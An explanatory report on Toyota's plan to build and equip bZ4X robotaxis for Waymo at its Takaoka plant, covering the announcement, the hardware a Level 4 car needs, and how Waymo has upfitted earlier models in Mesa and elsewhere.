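# Installing the Waymo Driver in Toyota bZ4X robotaxis at the Takaoka plant

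## What will Toyota build at Takaoka for Waymo?

Toyota will build self-driving taxis for Waymo, the American robotaxi company, at its Takaoka plant in Toyota City, Japan. The two companies announced the plan on 30 October 2026. The car is the bZ4X, a battery-electric crossover that Toyota already sells to the public, as the bZ in North America. Toyota will both assemble the car and install its self-driving hardware at Takaoka. The first of these cars should start running in Japan in 2027.

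Waymo started in 2009 as Google's Self-Driving Car Project and now belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. It runs a ride-hailing service in which passengers order a car through an app and the car arrives with nobody at the wheel. Toyota (2025) reported in April 2025 that the service provided more than a quarter of a million trips a week in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin. By September 2026 Waymo had taken its driverless cars to 15 cities, according to its *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* (2026).

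Waymo develops the Waymo Driver, a complete self-driving system of sensors, onboard computer and software, but does not make cars. Saswat Panigrahi, its chief product officer, stressed this at a press event in Tokyo in March 2026, according to Road to Autonomy's *Will Tokyo Be Waymo’s First Toyota Market?* (2026). Every Waymo robotaxi therefore starts as another company's car. Herger (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota Announce Robotaxi Partnership*, lists three models before the Toyota: the Jaguar I-Pace, the Ojai from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, and the Hyundai Ioniq 5.

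The bZ4X robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle on the scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses to grade driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 system does all the driving and needs no human ready to take over, but it works only under defined conditions, usually within a mapped part of a city. A Level 3 car may still need a person to take back control, and a Level 5 car is not limited to defined conditions.

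The Takaoka plan uses factory integration, in which the plant that assembles the car also installs the self-driving hardware. Until now Waymo has relied on upfitting, in which the carmaker delivers a finished base vehicle without self-driving hardware and workers at a separate site add the Waymo Driver. Waymo still uses upfitting, and in October 2026 it reported that production of a new version of the Ojai was ramping up at its "driver integration plant" in Mesa, Arizona (Waymo, 2026). The change matters because Waymo's service can grow only as fast as its supply of equipped cars. Waymo wrote in *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) that meeting demand "requires a growing fleet of vehicles" integrated with its Driver.

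### What the companies have stated

The announcement has only two sentences about production. In the English release, Toyota (2026) named the Takaoka plant and wrote that all the work, including assembling the base vehicle and installing Waymo's self-driving hardware, would happen "under one roof". Waymo (2026) posted the same text on its blog and added nothing about the plant.

Toyota and Waymo will begin "initial operations to test and validate" a bZ4X fleet in Japan in 2027, and they plan to send cars to the United Kingdom and other Waymo markets in the following years. Britain probably comes next because one version of the car could serve both countries. Jiji Press points out in *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (2026) that right-hand-drive cars are the norm in both. Pappas (2026) notes in *Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ* that it is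 still unclear whether the car will ever reach Waymo's American cities.

The companies said more about the passenger features, which will include generous rear legroom, automatic doors, a power liftgate and ambient lighting. The automatic doors and liftgate serve a practical purpose, since a robotaxi has no driver to close them if a passenger leaves them open.

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said that Waymo chose Toyota for the "legendary safety, reliability, and quality" of its vehicles. He also said that Waymo is "up to 20x safer than human drivers" for serious crash injuries in the areas where it operates, which is the company's own figure and describes its record with other cars. Hiroki Nakajima, an executive vice president of Toyota, argued that safety technology does the most good when it reaches the most people, and that the partnership would help to spread it.

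Neither man mentioned the cost of a car or the output of the plant. On speed, the companies said only that they would "accelerate scaling" Level 4 vehicles around the world. The idea that factory integration will make robotaxis cheaper or help fleets grow faster is so far an inference outsiders have drawn from the arrangement, though it may turn out to be reasonable.

### From the 2025 agreement to the plant

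The plan began with a preliminary agreement on 30 April 2025, in which the companies committed only "to explore a collaboration". Woven by Toyota, the carmaker's software subsidiary, was likely to join them. They wanted to develop "a new autonomous vehicle platform" together and see how Waymo's technology could improve the cars that Toyota sells to private owners. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's other co-chief executive, also spoke of bringing Toyota's vehicles into the ride-hailing fleet. The companies' public position had hardly changed by the March 2026 event in Tokyo, where, according to Road to Autonomy, Panigrahi said that Waymo planned to collaborate with Toyota and that the two were "exploring together what we can do". They did not name a model, factory or year until October 2026.

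Toyota has adapted a car from its existing range, the bZ4X. Pappas describes sensors on the roof, bumpers, front fenders, tailgate and rear spoiler, with the rest of the bodywork carried over from the standard car. The "new autonomous vehicle platform" in the 2025 text could have meant a vehicle designed from the start as a robotaxi, with no steering wheel or with a cabin built around passengers. The October release does not mention that platform, so it is unclear whether the bZ4X is the platform or whether the companies still intend to build another vehicle.

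The talks on privately owned cars have produced less. The Decoder's *Waymo and Toyota begin exploring self-driving tech for personal vehicles* noted in 2025 that the companies had given no results or timeline for that work. In 2026 they wrote that they would "continue to explore" it. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid told Automotive News Europe in April 2025 that nobody had yet found a business model that works for robotaxis, and that Waymo might feel it had to find enough revenue to cover its costs. Licensing its technology to a carmaker could help it do that with lower operating costs, though Waymo had resisted such arrangements in the past.

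Jiji Press reported that Toyota plans to start making passenger cars with a self-driving system in 2028, using artificial intelligence it has developed itself. The Polish article *Toyota wpuszcza Waymo na taśmę produkcyjną* (iMagazine, 2026) argues that Toyota is adopting the leader's software instead of spending billions to catch up. That may be right for robotaxis, but Toyota appears to be keeping open the options of using Waymo's software or its own in the cars it sells to families.

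### What starts in 2027

Toyota's English and Japanese versions of the announcement differ slightly on what will happen in 2027. According to the English subtitle, the companies will begin to "scale" a bZ4X fleet in Japan that year, which suggests the fleet will grow from the first year. According to the subtitle of the Japanese version, Toyota's *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026), the cars will start operation in 2027. The Japanese word for "operation" here is *unkō*, which is used for running a bus or taxi service.

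The body text is more cautious than the subtitle in both languages. In English, the initial operations are for testing and validation. In Japanese, they *include* testing and validation, so they could also include something more, such as passenger rides later in the year, though the text doesn't promise this. Neither body text gives a date for expanding the fleet, so the safest reading is that a test fleet of bZ4Xs will start running in 2027, but the "scaling" in the subtitle may come later.

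The English and Japanese versions also differ a few lines further down, where the English describes the partnership as a milestone in the "expansion" of Japan's first fully autonomous ride-hailing service using domestically made cars, and the Japanese describes it as a large step towards *realising* such a service. The Japanese wording is more accurate, because in October 2026 Waymo had no public driverless service in Japan to expand.

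Journalists' accounts differ in the same way. Jiji Press reported that Toyota would launch Japan's first driverless taxis in 2027. News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027* also reports that a service will begin that year, and attributes the date to Toyota. Moon (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota will soon start testing their robotaxis in Japan*, described the 2027 step as a test, which is closer to the body of the companies' text.

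Part of the confusion comes from combining the Takaoka announcement with a separate plan for Tokyo, and concluding that Takaoka will supply the Tokyo taxis. In September 2026 Waymo announced that it intended to carry its first public passengers in Tokyo without a driver in 2027, with the taxi app GO and the taxi operator Nihon Kotsu, and then expand gradually to around 100 vehicles. Both steps depend on approval from the authorities and on Waymo finishing its own validation. Herger comes close to combining the two plans by describing a bZ4X robotaxi fleet on Tokyo's streets by 2027.

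The companies have not made that connection. The October release mentions Tokyo only in its dateline, and News On Japan reported on the day of the announcement that the companies had yet to decide where the cars would operate. In a blog post of 3 November, *【産業調査】トヨタ×Waymo、自動運転bZ4Xを高岡工場で量産へ*, the consultant Daisuke Imaizumi (2026) points out that nobody has officially announced that bZ4Xs will make up the 100 cars, and that no concrete plan exists for taking the bZ4X to cities across Japan. Based on the published text, Waymo could open its Tokyo service with one of its older models while the bZ4X is still in testing, or use the bZ4X from the first day if validation goes quickly.

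### On the assembly line, or beside it?

Several reports went further than the companies in describing where in the plant the hardware goes in, which matters a good deal for cost and speed. On the day of the announcement, TecStudio's *Waymo escolhe Toyota bZ4X como próximo robotáxi e muda forma de fabricar* (2026) said Toyota would make the robotaxi on its assembly line. The Polish article in iMagazine is more specific, saying that robots on the "main production line" will assemble the body, install the battery and calibrate the cameras, laser sensors and computers, all on the same conveyor. It cites no source for this.

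Neither version of the release contains anything of the kind. The words "main line" do not appear, and nor does any mention of robots or calibration. "Under one roof" is compatible with at least three layouts:

- Workers install the hardware at stations on the main line, while the car is still moving through assembly. Each task then has to fit the pace of the line.
- The finished car leaves the line and goes to a separate workshop in the same plant, where the installation can take as long as it needs.
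- The line handles the parts that are easiest to reach while the car is open, such as cables and brackets, and a separate team mounts the sensors and the computer afterwards.

The Japanese text is even less specific. In it, Toyota wrote only that it would carry out the whole series of steps "at the same plant". A car plant can have many buildings, so the single roof may be a figure of speech.

All three layouts count as factory integration, but some are larger changes than others. In the second, Takaoka would do much the same work as the Mesa plant, without the journey between two sites. That seems the likelier arrangement for a first test fleet, since a small number of cars would hardly justify rearranging a line designed for volume. This is a guess based on the economics of car plants, though, and Toyota may already have prepared the line for larger numbers. Pappas reports only what the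 companies have established, which is that existing Waymo cars usually receive their sensors and computers after they leave the carmaker's factory, while the new Toyota will receive them at Takaoka.

### Terms the companies have not disclosed

The release doesn't say how many cars will be in the test fleet or in service in any later year. The English phrase "high-volume, domestically manufactured vehicles" describes the kind of vehicle the service will use, not the size of the order. The Japanese equivalent, *ryōsansha*, is the ordinary word for a mass-production car. Toyota can build the bZ4X in large numbers for the public and still equip only a few dozen for Waymo. The only reported fleet size, about 100 cars for Tokyo, comes from the other announcement.

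The companies have not given a price for the base vehicle or the equipped car, or a start date for production. If tests begin in 2027, some cars must be built by then, but the companies have not said in which month the plant will start or whether the first cars will come from regular production. iMagazine reports that production will start in 2027, which is probably an inference from the test date.

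Toyota also hasn't said who will own the cars. It describes them as vehicles for Waymo's ride-hailing service, but Waymo could buy them outright, lease them from Toyota or a finance company, or use cars owned by a Japanese taxi operator. Imaizumi counts the $16 billion of equity and $5 billion of debt that Waymo raised in 2026 as money for expanding its fleet. Waymo could therefore evidently afford to buy the cars, but this doesn't show what terms it has agreed with Toyota.

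The contract's length and any minimum order are also unknown, which makes it hard to judge how much Toyota would be willing to invest in special equipment at Takaoka. Later coverage has not supplied the missing details. Four days after the announcement, Pappas noted that Toyota had not gone into the car's specifications, and the iMagazine article of 9 November gives no order size, price or contract term.

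## What does a bZ4X need before it can drive itself?

The bZ4X that Toyota sells to the public can already steer, brake and park itself in some situations, as long as a driver supervises. A Level 4 version needs many more sensors, a much more powerful computer, and a backup for each system whose failure a driver would otherwise have to handle. The robotaxi has no published specifications, so the best guides to it are Toyota's documentation of the ordinary car and Waymo's descriptions of the Waymo Driver on other models.

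### The production car

Toyota launched the bZ4X in Japan in May 2022 (Toyota, 2022). The car is built on e-TNGA, a platform for electric cars that Toyota developed with Subaru. A platform is the floor structure and mechanical layout that several models share. In e-TNGA, the battery lies flat under the cabin. A single unit called an eAxle combines the motor, the gears and the inverter, which converts the battery's direct current into alternating current for the motor.

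Toyota began taking orders for a revised bZ4X in October 2025. Toyota's Japanese fact sheet lists a 74.7 kWh battery with 104 cells, up from 96, and a range of 746 km with front-wheel drive or 687 km with four-wheel drive. The British range figures are lower, at 566 km and 468 km, mainly because the European test includes a motorway-speed phase that the Japanese test omits. Toyota (2026) lists the British battery at 73.1 kWh, also with 104 cells, so the two capacities probably come from measuring the same battery in different ways.

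The four-wheel-drive bZ4X has a 167 kW motor at the front and an 87 kW motor at the rear, with a combined maximum output of 252 kW. Pappas's figure of 160 kW is the maximum output before the revision. It is not known whether the robotaxi will have one motor or two.

The car's driver-assistance package, Toyota Safety Sense, uses a forward-facing camera and radar to brake for pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles and to help with steering. Four more cameras are available to show the driver the area immediately around the car. An automated parking system can move the car in or out of a space while its owner stands outside with a smartphone. The bZ4X Touring, a sister model with a larger boot, includes a system that helps in motorway traffic jams, but only while the driver is facing forward (Toyota, 2026). These systems can work with few sensors because the driver remains responsible for whatever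 the sensors miss.

### Cameras, lidar, radar and microphones

The current Waymo Driver, the sixth generation, uses 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of external microphones (Waymo, 2024). Together, these sensors cover every direction around the car, up to 500 metres away.

Each type of sensor makes up for a weakness in the others. Cameras record colour and fine detail, so the software needs them to read traffic lights and signs, but they depend on light and a clean lens. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, which gives the distance and shape of an object even in complete darkness. Radar works similarly with radio waves, and although its pictures are coarser, it measures speed directly and copes better with rain, fog and snow. The microphones detect sirens and help to locate them, sometimes before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Waymo places them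 around the dome on the roof to hear sirens clearly with less wind noise.

The fifth generation, which Waymo (2020) fitted to the Jaguar I-Pace, needed more hardware. It had one lidar with a 360-degree view, four short-range lidars around the sides, and several groups of cameras, including some that could see around a truck ahead. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Unveils Its 5th Generation Autonomous Driving Technology* (2020) reports 29 cameras and five lidars. Electrek calculated that the sixth generation has 42% fewer sensors, which matches a fall from 40 to 23 if the older system also had six radars.

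Most of the reduction came from the cameras. A wider lens covers more of the street but leaves fewer pixels for each pedestrian, so a camera needs more pixels to cover a wider angle without losing detail. Waymo (2026) said that its new 17-megapixel sensor lets it cover the surroundings with fewer cameras than 5- or 8-megapixel sensors would need. If all 13 cameras use it, they produce about 221 megapixels in total, and matching that with 8-megapixel cameras would take 28. This comparison is illustrative, since the older cars' cameras may have had a different resolution.

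Waymo also moved more of the processing into its own chips, and it credits better sensor placement for part of the reduction in sensors. The cameras, lidars and radars still have overlapping coverage, so the car doesn't depend on a single sensor in any direction. Having fewer sensors should also make factory installation easier, since each one needs a mount, a cable and calibration.

### The computer and its custom chip

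The computer has to process all this data inside the car within milliseconds, because waiting for a distant data centre would take too long. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (20 August 2026) describes the computer as "designed like two independent engines". The two halves normally share the work, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over.

The same post introduced a custom chip, made with a 5-nanometre process, that processes raw data from the cameras, lidars and radars. It removes noise from dark images, for example, and runs the models that combine the sensors' readings. The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* points out that the chip prepares information for the driving system but does not decide what the car should do. Waymo still uses other companies' processors, and its supplier list includes Nvidia and AMD.

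The computer has two of these chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026). Waymo puts their performance at more than 1,000 trillion operations a second. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a set of live notes from a chip conference, lists only 160 trillion per chip for one common type of calculation, or 320 trillion for two. The larger figure may count simpler calculations or other processors on the same chip, but Waymo hasn't explained the difference.

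For a carmaker, the chip's heat matters more than its speed. ServeTheHome recorded a limit of under 75 watts per chip, and the rest of the computer adds to that. Waymo connects the computer to the car's own liquid cooling system, and said at the conference that the coolant can reach 60°C in a car sitting in the Phoenix summer sun. The bZ4X already has two coolant circuits, one warmer than the other, and its air conditioning helps chill the battery when necessary. Toyota would have to connect the computer to one of these circuits or add a separate one.

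The computer also needs space. It once filled the whole boot of Waymo's cars, but Waymo shrank it to fit under the boot floor of the I-Pace, leaving the luggage space free (Waymo, 2020). The bZ4X has some room under its boot floor, where owners keep the tool kit and charging cable, but it is unclear whether the computer would fit there.

### How much range do the electronics use?

The computer and sensors run on the same battery that moves the car, and they keep drawing power even when the car is stopped at a red light or waiting for a passenger. Waymo hasn't published the total load, so the calculation below assumes a constant 1 kW over a ten-hour shift. It also assumes that the battery's full 74.7 kWh is usable and that the car travels 7.2 km per kWh, based on Toyota's British consumption figure for the front-wheel-drive version.

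- **Energy used by the electronics:** 1 kW × 10 hours = 10 kWh
- **Share of the battery:** 10 ÷ 74.7 = about 13%
- **Range lost:** 10 kWh × 7.2 km per kWh = 72 km

The car could then travel about 465 km on a full battery instead of 537 km. The loss is proportional to the load, so a 500 W load would reduce the range by 36 km and a 2 kW load by 144 km. The load uses energy for as long as it runs, however far the car travels, so the car loses more range in slow traffic.

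A city taxi would probably still get through the ten-hour shift. At an average of 20 km/h, it would cover 200 km and use about 28 kWh for driving. The electronics would bring the total to 38 kWh, or about half the battery. Heating, air conditioning and drag from the roof and fender sensors would add to this. Toyota says a 150 kW fast charger takes the battery from 10% to 80% in about 28 minutes, so replacing the 10 kWh used by the electronics would take five or six minutes. The electronics would also raise the electricity bill and the cooling load.

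### Cleaning and wiring

A robotaxi has no driver to wipe a dirty camera and may run for many hours before anyone looks at it, so it has to clean its own sensors. Waymo equipped its fifth-generation sensors with wipers and nozzles, and the sixth generation has built-in cleaning systems that the company can adapt for colder climates. Nozzles need fluid, so the car also has to carry a tank, pumps and hoses that reach sensors at both ends of the car.

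The car also needs a larger wiring harness, because every sensor needs power and a data connection to the computer. At an assumed ten images a second and 12 bits per pixel, one 17-megapixel camera produces about 2 gigabits of raw data a second. The networks that most cars use for brake and steering messages carry a few megabits a second at most, so the cameras need their own high-speed cables. These have to run through the roof pillars, under the carpet and across the tailgate hinge without rubbing against metal or letting in water.

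### Backup systems and control of the car

If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can usually still turn the wheels through the steering column and push the brake pedal hard enough to stop. A Level 4 car may have nobody in the driver's seat, so it needs a second way to steer and brake, and a second power supply for both. These redundant systems only have to work long enough to bring the car to a safe stop.

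The two paths also have to be independent. A second brake motor is of little use if it shares a fuse with the first, as is a second computer if both send their commands through the same cable. Redundancy therefore affects much of the car, including its low-voltage batteries, fuses, cables and control units.

The bZ4X's drive motors can also slow the car by acting as generators, but they can't replace a second braking system because a full battery has little room for the energy they recover and their braking force fades as the car comes to a stop. Toyota has developed a version of the bZ4X with steer-by-wire, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the tyres. In 2022 Toyota planned to sell that version first in China and was still considering when to bring it to Japan. Steer-by-wire suits a self-driving car because electronics already do all the steering, but it makes a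 backup even more important. Neither Toyota nor Waymo has described the robotaxi's steering, brakes or backup power.

The Waymo computer also needs an interface to set the car's steering angle, acceleration and braking, and to control smaller things such as the indicators and horn. The car must send back its speed and any faults. The automated parking system can already move a bZ4X with nobody inside, but only at very low speed and with the owner nearby. Waymo needs the same control at every speed its service allows. The car also has to respond quickly. Waymo measures the delay from when a camera captures an image to when the car acts, so slow brakes would offset some of the time its computer saves.

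### Doors and liftgate

The automatic doors probably need more work than their listing as a comfort feature suggests. They both open and close automatically, according to Toyota's Japanese announcement. Toyota seems to have kept the hinged doors and added motors, since the bodywork is largely unchanged. The Ojai has sliding doors, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Says Its Next-Gen Ojai Robotaxis Are Ready For Prime Time*.

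A hinged door can swing into the path of a passing cyclist. The ordinary bZ4X can already warn passengers about vehicles approaching from behind, but a powered door needs to stay shut until the cyclist has passed. The doors therefore need a connection to the self-driving system, whose short-range lidars provide precise distances that Waymo says are critical in situations such as opening car doors. They also need motors, and sensors that stop them from trapping a hand. The power liftgate needs similar protection.

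Some of the other passenger features will need less work. Toyota already offers ambient lighting on the standard car, and the car's long wheelbase provides much of the rear legroom.

### Which version of the Waymo Driver will it carry?

Toyota and Waymo have not said which generation of the Waymo Driver the bZ4X will carry, or whether it will have the custom chip. Waymo refers only to its "AV hardware" (autonomous-vehicle hardware).

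The sixth-generation Waymo Driver is the most likely choice for the bZ4X. Waymo designed it for several different vehicles, including the Ojai and the Hyundai Ioniq 5, and has called it the main system for its next stage of expansion. Waymo introduced the fifth generation in March 2020 and the sixth in August 2024. Another gap of that length would put the seventh in early 2029, well after the first bZ4X tests, though the company could move faster this time.

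The bZ4X will probably also get the custom chip if it gets the sixth-generation Waymo Driver. ServeTheHome noted that Waymo already uses the chip in sixth-generation cars, but according to The Next Web, nobody has said how many Ojais have it.

Pappas lists where the sensors sit on the car Toyota has shown but not how many there are, so that car doesn't settle the question. Waymo rearranges its sensors to suit each model, so their positions on the bZ4X may differ from those on the Ojai even if the parts are the same. The roof sensors may also limit which version of the bZ4X Toyota can use. The top version in Japan is available with a large glass roof that has no central reinforcement, and a sensor dome would be easier to mount on a steel roof.

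### Which parts are hard to add late?

A worker would have to take apart much more of a finished car to install some parts than others. Neither company has published a ranking, so the one below is an engineering judgement based on each part's location in the car.

| Part | What it takes to add it to a finished car | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Roof sensors and microphones | Bolt on a mount, seal the holes and connect the cables | Low |
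| Bumper, fender, tailgate and spoiler sensors | Replace or modify outer panels that come off easily | Low to moderate |
| Computer | Fit it in the boot and connect it to power and coolant | Moderate |
| Sensor cleaning | Add a tank and pumps, then run hoses to the sensors | Moderate |
| Automatic doors | Open the doors and add motors, latches and safety sensors | Moderate to high |
| Wiring harness | Remove seats, carpet, trim and roof lining | High |
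| Control interface | Change the software in Toyota's own control units | High without Toyota's help |
| Backup steering, braking and power | Find space for new parts, redesign the systems around them and test the car again | Very high |

The parts at the top of the table are mostly Waymo's own, and they change with each generation of its Driver. The hardest parts belong to the car itself. This helps explain why Waymo works with carmakers to supply base vehicles that are "Waymo Driver ready", even when it plans to add the sensors and computer at its own site. Waymo hasn't listed what that phrase covers, but it probably includes the control interface and the backup systems.

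Toyota would therefore have to design the backup brakes and steering into the bZ4X wherever the final installation happens. Moving that installation to Takaoka probably makes the most difference for the harness, hoses and door motors. Workers can fit these fairly easily while the car is still open, but would have to remove finished trim to reach the same places later.

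## How has Waymo fitted out its cars until now?

Every car in Waymo's ride-hailing service so far has been upfitted, often in a different country from where the carmaker built it. The amount of work left for the upfitting site varies by model, because some carmakers now do more of the preparation in their own plants.

### A car's route through the process

Chris Bonelli, a Waymo communications manager, gave the best account of the process to Automotive Dive, a trade publication, in 2025. At the time, Waymo and Magna, a Canadian car-parts maker, were equipping Jaguar I-Paces in Mesa, Arizona. Workers there put together the components of the Waymo Driver, which Bonelli called sub-assembly, and then installed them in the car, which he called general assembly. Somebody then drove the car manually to validate its hardware and software before Waymo commissioned it for passengers.

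Bonelli did not describe the physical work on the car in any detail. The table below adds the missing steps, inferred from what the parts require.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Building | The carmaker assembles a base vehicle | Documented |
| Transport | The vehicle travels to the upfitting site | Documented |
| Receiving | Staff check it for damage and park it until its turn comes | Inferred |
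| Sub-assembly | Workers put together sensor and computer units away from the car | Documented |
| Opening | Workers remove trim, roof lining and some outer panels | Inferred |
| General assembly | Workers install the wiring, computer and sensors | Stage documented, details inferred |
| Closing | Workers refit the trim and seal any new holes | Inferred |
| Calibration | Staff measure exactly where each sensor sits and points | Inferred |
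| Validation | A person drives the car to test the new system | Documented |
| Commissioning | Waymo completes the checks and software set-up for passenger service | Stage documented, details inferred |
| Dispatch | The car drives into local service or travels to a depot elsewhere | Documented |

Mesa's workers have to open up the car and close it again only because the carmaker has already finished it. This takes time, adds nothing to the robotaxi, and can cause damage, such as a broken clip or a refitted panel that lets in water. How much of the car they take apart is not public, and it probably varies a good deal between models.

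Sub-assembly limits the delay because workers can build and test a roof unit on a bench while the car waits outside. The car then occupies a place in the plant only while they attach and connect the unit.

The process must include calibration, although Bonelli mentioned only "hardware and software checks". The software combines readings from many sensors, so even a small error in a sensor's recorded direction matters. If a camera's recorded direction is off by 0.1 degrees, an object 500 metres ahead appears about 87 centimetres to one side of its true position. An error of one degree shifts it almost nine metres, or more than two traffic lanes.

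A car can also wait a long time before the work starts. Waymo received its last I-Paces from Jaguar in early 2025 and planned to keep equipping them through 2026, so some would have waited a year or more.

### The Pacifica, the I-Pace and the Detroit plant

Waymo's first large fleet consisted of Pacifica minivans, which Chrysler assembled in Windsor, Ontario. newmobility.news' *Waymo starts free ride-hailing with new Ojai robotaxi* describes both the Pacifica and the I-Pace as regular consumer cars converted into robotaxis with significant engineering compromises. The Pacifica still differed slightly from the consumer minivan, because engineers from Waymo and Chrysler altered its electrical system, powertrain, chassis and structure to suit the self-driving hardware.

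Magna built the I-Pace for Jaguar in Austria, as Quartz notes, and then equipped it for Waymo in the United States. Magna might have been able to install Waymo's hardware in Austria, and no public explanation exists for why it didn't. The most likely reason is that Waymo needed only a few thousand cars over several years, while Jaguar also sold the I-Pace to private buyers.

Before Mesa, Waymo and Magna ran an upfitting plant in Detroit, which closed in 2024. Its output is unknown, but Waymo had more than 1,500 cars in commercial service by May 2025, when Mesa was still new, so Detroit had probably equipped most of them. Detroit was a good place to find car workers and suppliers, but Waymo had no passenger service there, so each finished car had to be moved to another city before it could carry paying passengers. Mesa is in the Phoenix area, where Waymo has carried passengers for years.

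Quartz also reports that Waymo bought 20,000 I-Paces in 2018. That was probably the maximum size of the order, because later counts of the fleet are far lower. Jaguar stopped selling the model in 2024, according to Autocar's *More than 2000 Jaguar I-Pace EVs to become autonomous taxis*, which calls the last batch a "final delivery". Autocar says these cars would carry the sixth-generation Waymo Driver, but the 29 cameras it lists belong to the fifth generation.

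### The plant in Mesa

Waymo announced the Mesa plant on 5 May 2025. The building covers 239,000 square feet (about 22,200 square metres). Magna leases it and works there as Waymo's contract manufacturer. Waymo described the plant as a "multi-million dollar investment" that had created hundreds of jobs.

Its first large task was to equip more than 2,000 further I-Paces by the end of 2026. Waymo also planned to equip several models at once and to introduce an automated assembly line "over time". It said the plant would be able to build tens of thousands of robotaxis a year at full capacity. Taken literally, that means at least 20,000 a year, or 80 on each of 250 working days.

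Waymo has not published Mesa's output since then, but a recall allows a rough estimate. In June 2026, the company recalled 3,871 of its fifth-generation systems because the cars could drive into closed motorway construction zones, as Gil (2026) reported in *Waymo Recalls Over 3,800 Robotaxis*. Waymo uses that generation on the I-Pace, so it had probably equipped about that many I-Paces.

- **I-Paces added since May 2025:** 3,871 − 1,500 = about 2,370
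- **Monthly rate:** 2,370 ÷ 13.5 months = about 175
- **Daily rate:** 175 ÷ 21 working days = eight or nine

This estimate could be too high or too low. The 1,500 cars in May 2025 were only those in commercial service, so the later figure may include test cars that already existed. Waymo may also have retired some cars before the recall, in which case Mesa equipped more than estimated. Still, the estimate fits the plan for "over 2,000" cars well and suggests that Mesa finished most of them ahead of schedule. It also puts the plant's average pace at about a tenth of 80 cars a day.

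The Ojai, Waymo's newer van, has added little to the total so far. *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported about 300 in the commercial fleet in late August 2026, but ChinaTechNews is a minor outlet and gives no source for the figure. *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* (The Next Web) reported that Waymo was aiming for thousands on the road by the end of the year. Reaching even 2,000 by then would mean adding about 400 a month, more than twice the estimated rate for the I-Pace.

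Waymo may be approaching that pace but hasn't said so. In May 2026 it was still working to raise production to tens of thousands a year, according to *Waymo to Deploy New Ojai Robotaxi to Expand Public Rides*, a Bloomberg report on TTNews. Waymo also gave no number when it announced the new version of the Ojai in October.

The state of the automated line is also unclear. Automotive Dive listed it in 2025 among the equipment that Waymo and Magna were already installing, while Waymo itself said only "over time". Neither company has since announced that the line is running or updated the figure of "hundreds of jobs". People probably still do most of the installation by hand, because at eight or nine cars a day, with more than one model in the building, robots would stand idle for much of the shift.

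### From the plant to the first passenger

A car assigned to the Phoenix fleet can pick up its first public passenger less than 30 minutes after leaving the Mesa plant, according to a published figure. It drives itself out of the building and straight into service. A car for another city goes to a depot there first and can enter service within hours of arriving.

Waymo says new processes at the "end of line", the stage after workers have installed the hardware, greatly reduce the time and cost of getting a car ready for passengers, but it hasn't described them. The most plausible explanation is that the plant now completes the checks that depot staff used to do. If a car leaves the plant with its sensors calibrated, its software loaded and its test drive done, it can go straight into service.

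The 30-minute target does not include time inside the plant, so a car could spend weeks in the car park and days on the line and still meet it. The target also depends on the plant's location, because a car can drive itself into service only if it leaves the building inside or very near a Waymo service area. Takaoka has no Waymo service around it, so its first cars will need transport however well Toyota organises the installation.

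Waymo also reported the figure for a car and a city it knew well. The I-Pace had been carrying passengers in Phoenix for years, so Waymo only had to check that each new one matched the others. A new model has to go through a much longer validation first, as the bZ4X will in Japan.

Even so, the result weakens one argument for factory integration, because a separate upfitting site can send out cars that are ready for passengers. Moving the work into the carmaker's plant would save little time at the end of the process. Any large saving has to come earlier, from the time spent moving cars between sites, waiting and taking finished cars apart.

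### The Ojai, built in Ningbo and equipped in Mesa

Waymo and Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, planned the Ojai van for ride-hailing from the beginning, although private buyers in China can order a sister model, the Zeekr Mix. A team in Sweden designed the van, which has a flat floor and a low step. It began carrying public riders in May 2026.

The van's designers knew it would carry the Waymo Driver, so they could plan mounts for the sensors and paths for the cables. Workers in Mesa should therefore have fewer panels to remove and fewer holes to drill than on an I-Pace. This is an inference from the design, because Waymo hasn't compared the work on the two vehicles.

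The Ojai still goes through upfitting. Zeekr builds the base vehicle in Ningbo, China, and ships it to Mesa without any self-driving or connectivity technology. Waymo and Magna then add the sensors, computer and communications equipment.

American policy explains much of this route. The US Commerce Department has banned connected vehicles and related technology with links to China, so the van has to arrive without the electronics that would connect it to a network. The United States also charges a 100% tariff on electric cars from China, and The Next Web reports that the tariff on the Ojai applies to the lower value of a stripped-down vehicle. If Zeekr installed the Waymo Driver in Ningbo, the tariff would also apply to the value of that hardware, making an Ojai for American cities more expensive. Installing it there might also make the van illegal to import.

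Accounts differ on how complete the vehicle is when it reaches Arizona. TTNews describes an electric "skateboard" platform, which usually means a flat base with the battery, motors and wheels. The Next Web describes stripped-down bodies, and newmobility.news describes a physical structure that includes the chassis, battery and motors. TTNews also says that Waymo adds its system during "final assembly". If the van arrives without seats and trim, workers at Mesa can lay cables in an open cabin, much as they could in a car plant, which would remove one of the main disadvantages of upfitting for this model.

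### The Hyundai Ioniq 5, prepared in Georgia

Hyundai does more of the preparation itself. Under a partnership announced in October 2024 (Waymo, 2024), Hyundai assembles the Ioniq 5 at its electric-car plant in Georgia and delivers it with "specific autonomous-ready modifications like redundant hardware and power doors". Popa (2026), in *Hyundai's answer to the EV slowdown*, specifies that the redundant hardware is for steering and braking. Waymo's own equipment goes in after the car leaves the Georgia plant, as InsideEVs reported when the companies announced the deal. Popa writes that this happens at a plant in Arizona, presumably the one in Mesa. Mesa is almost 3,000 km from the Georgia plant in a straight line.

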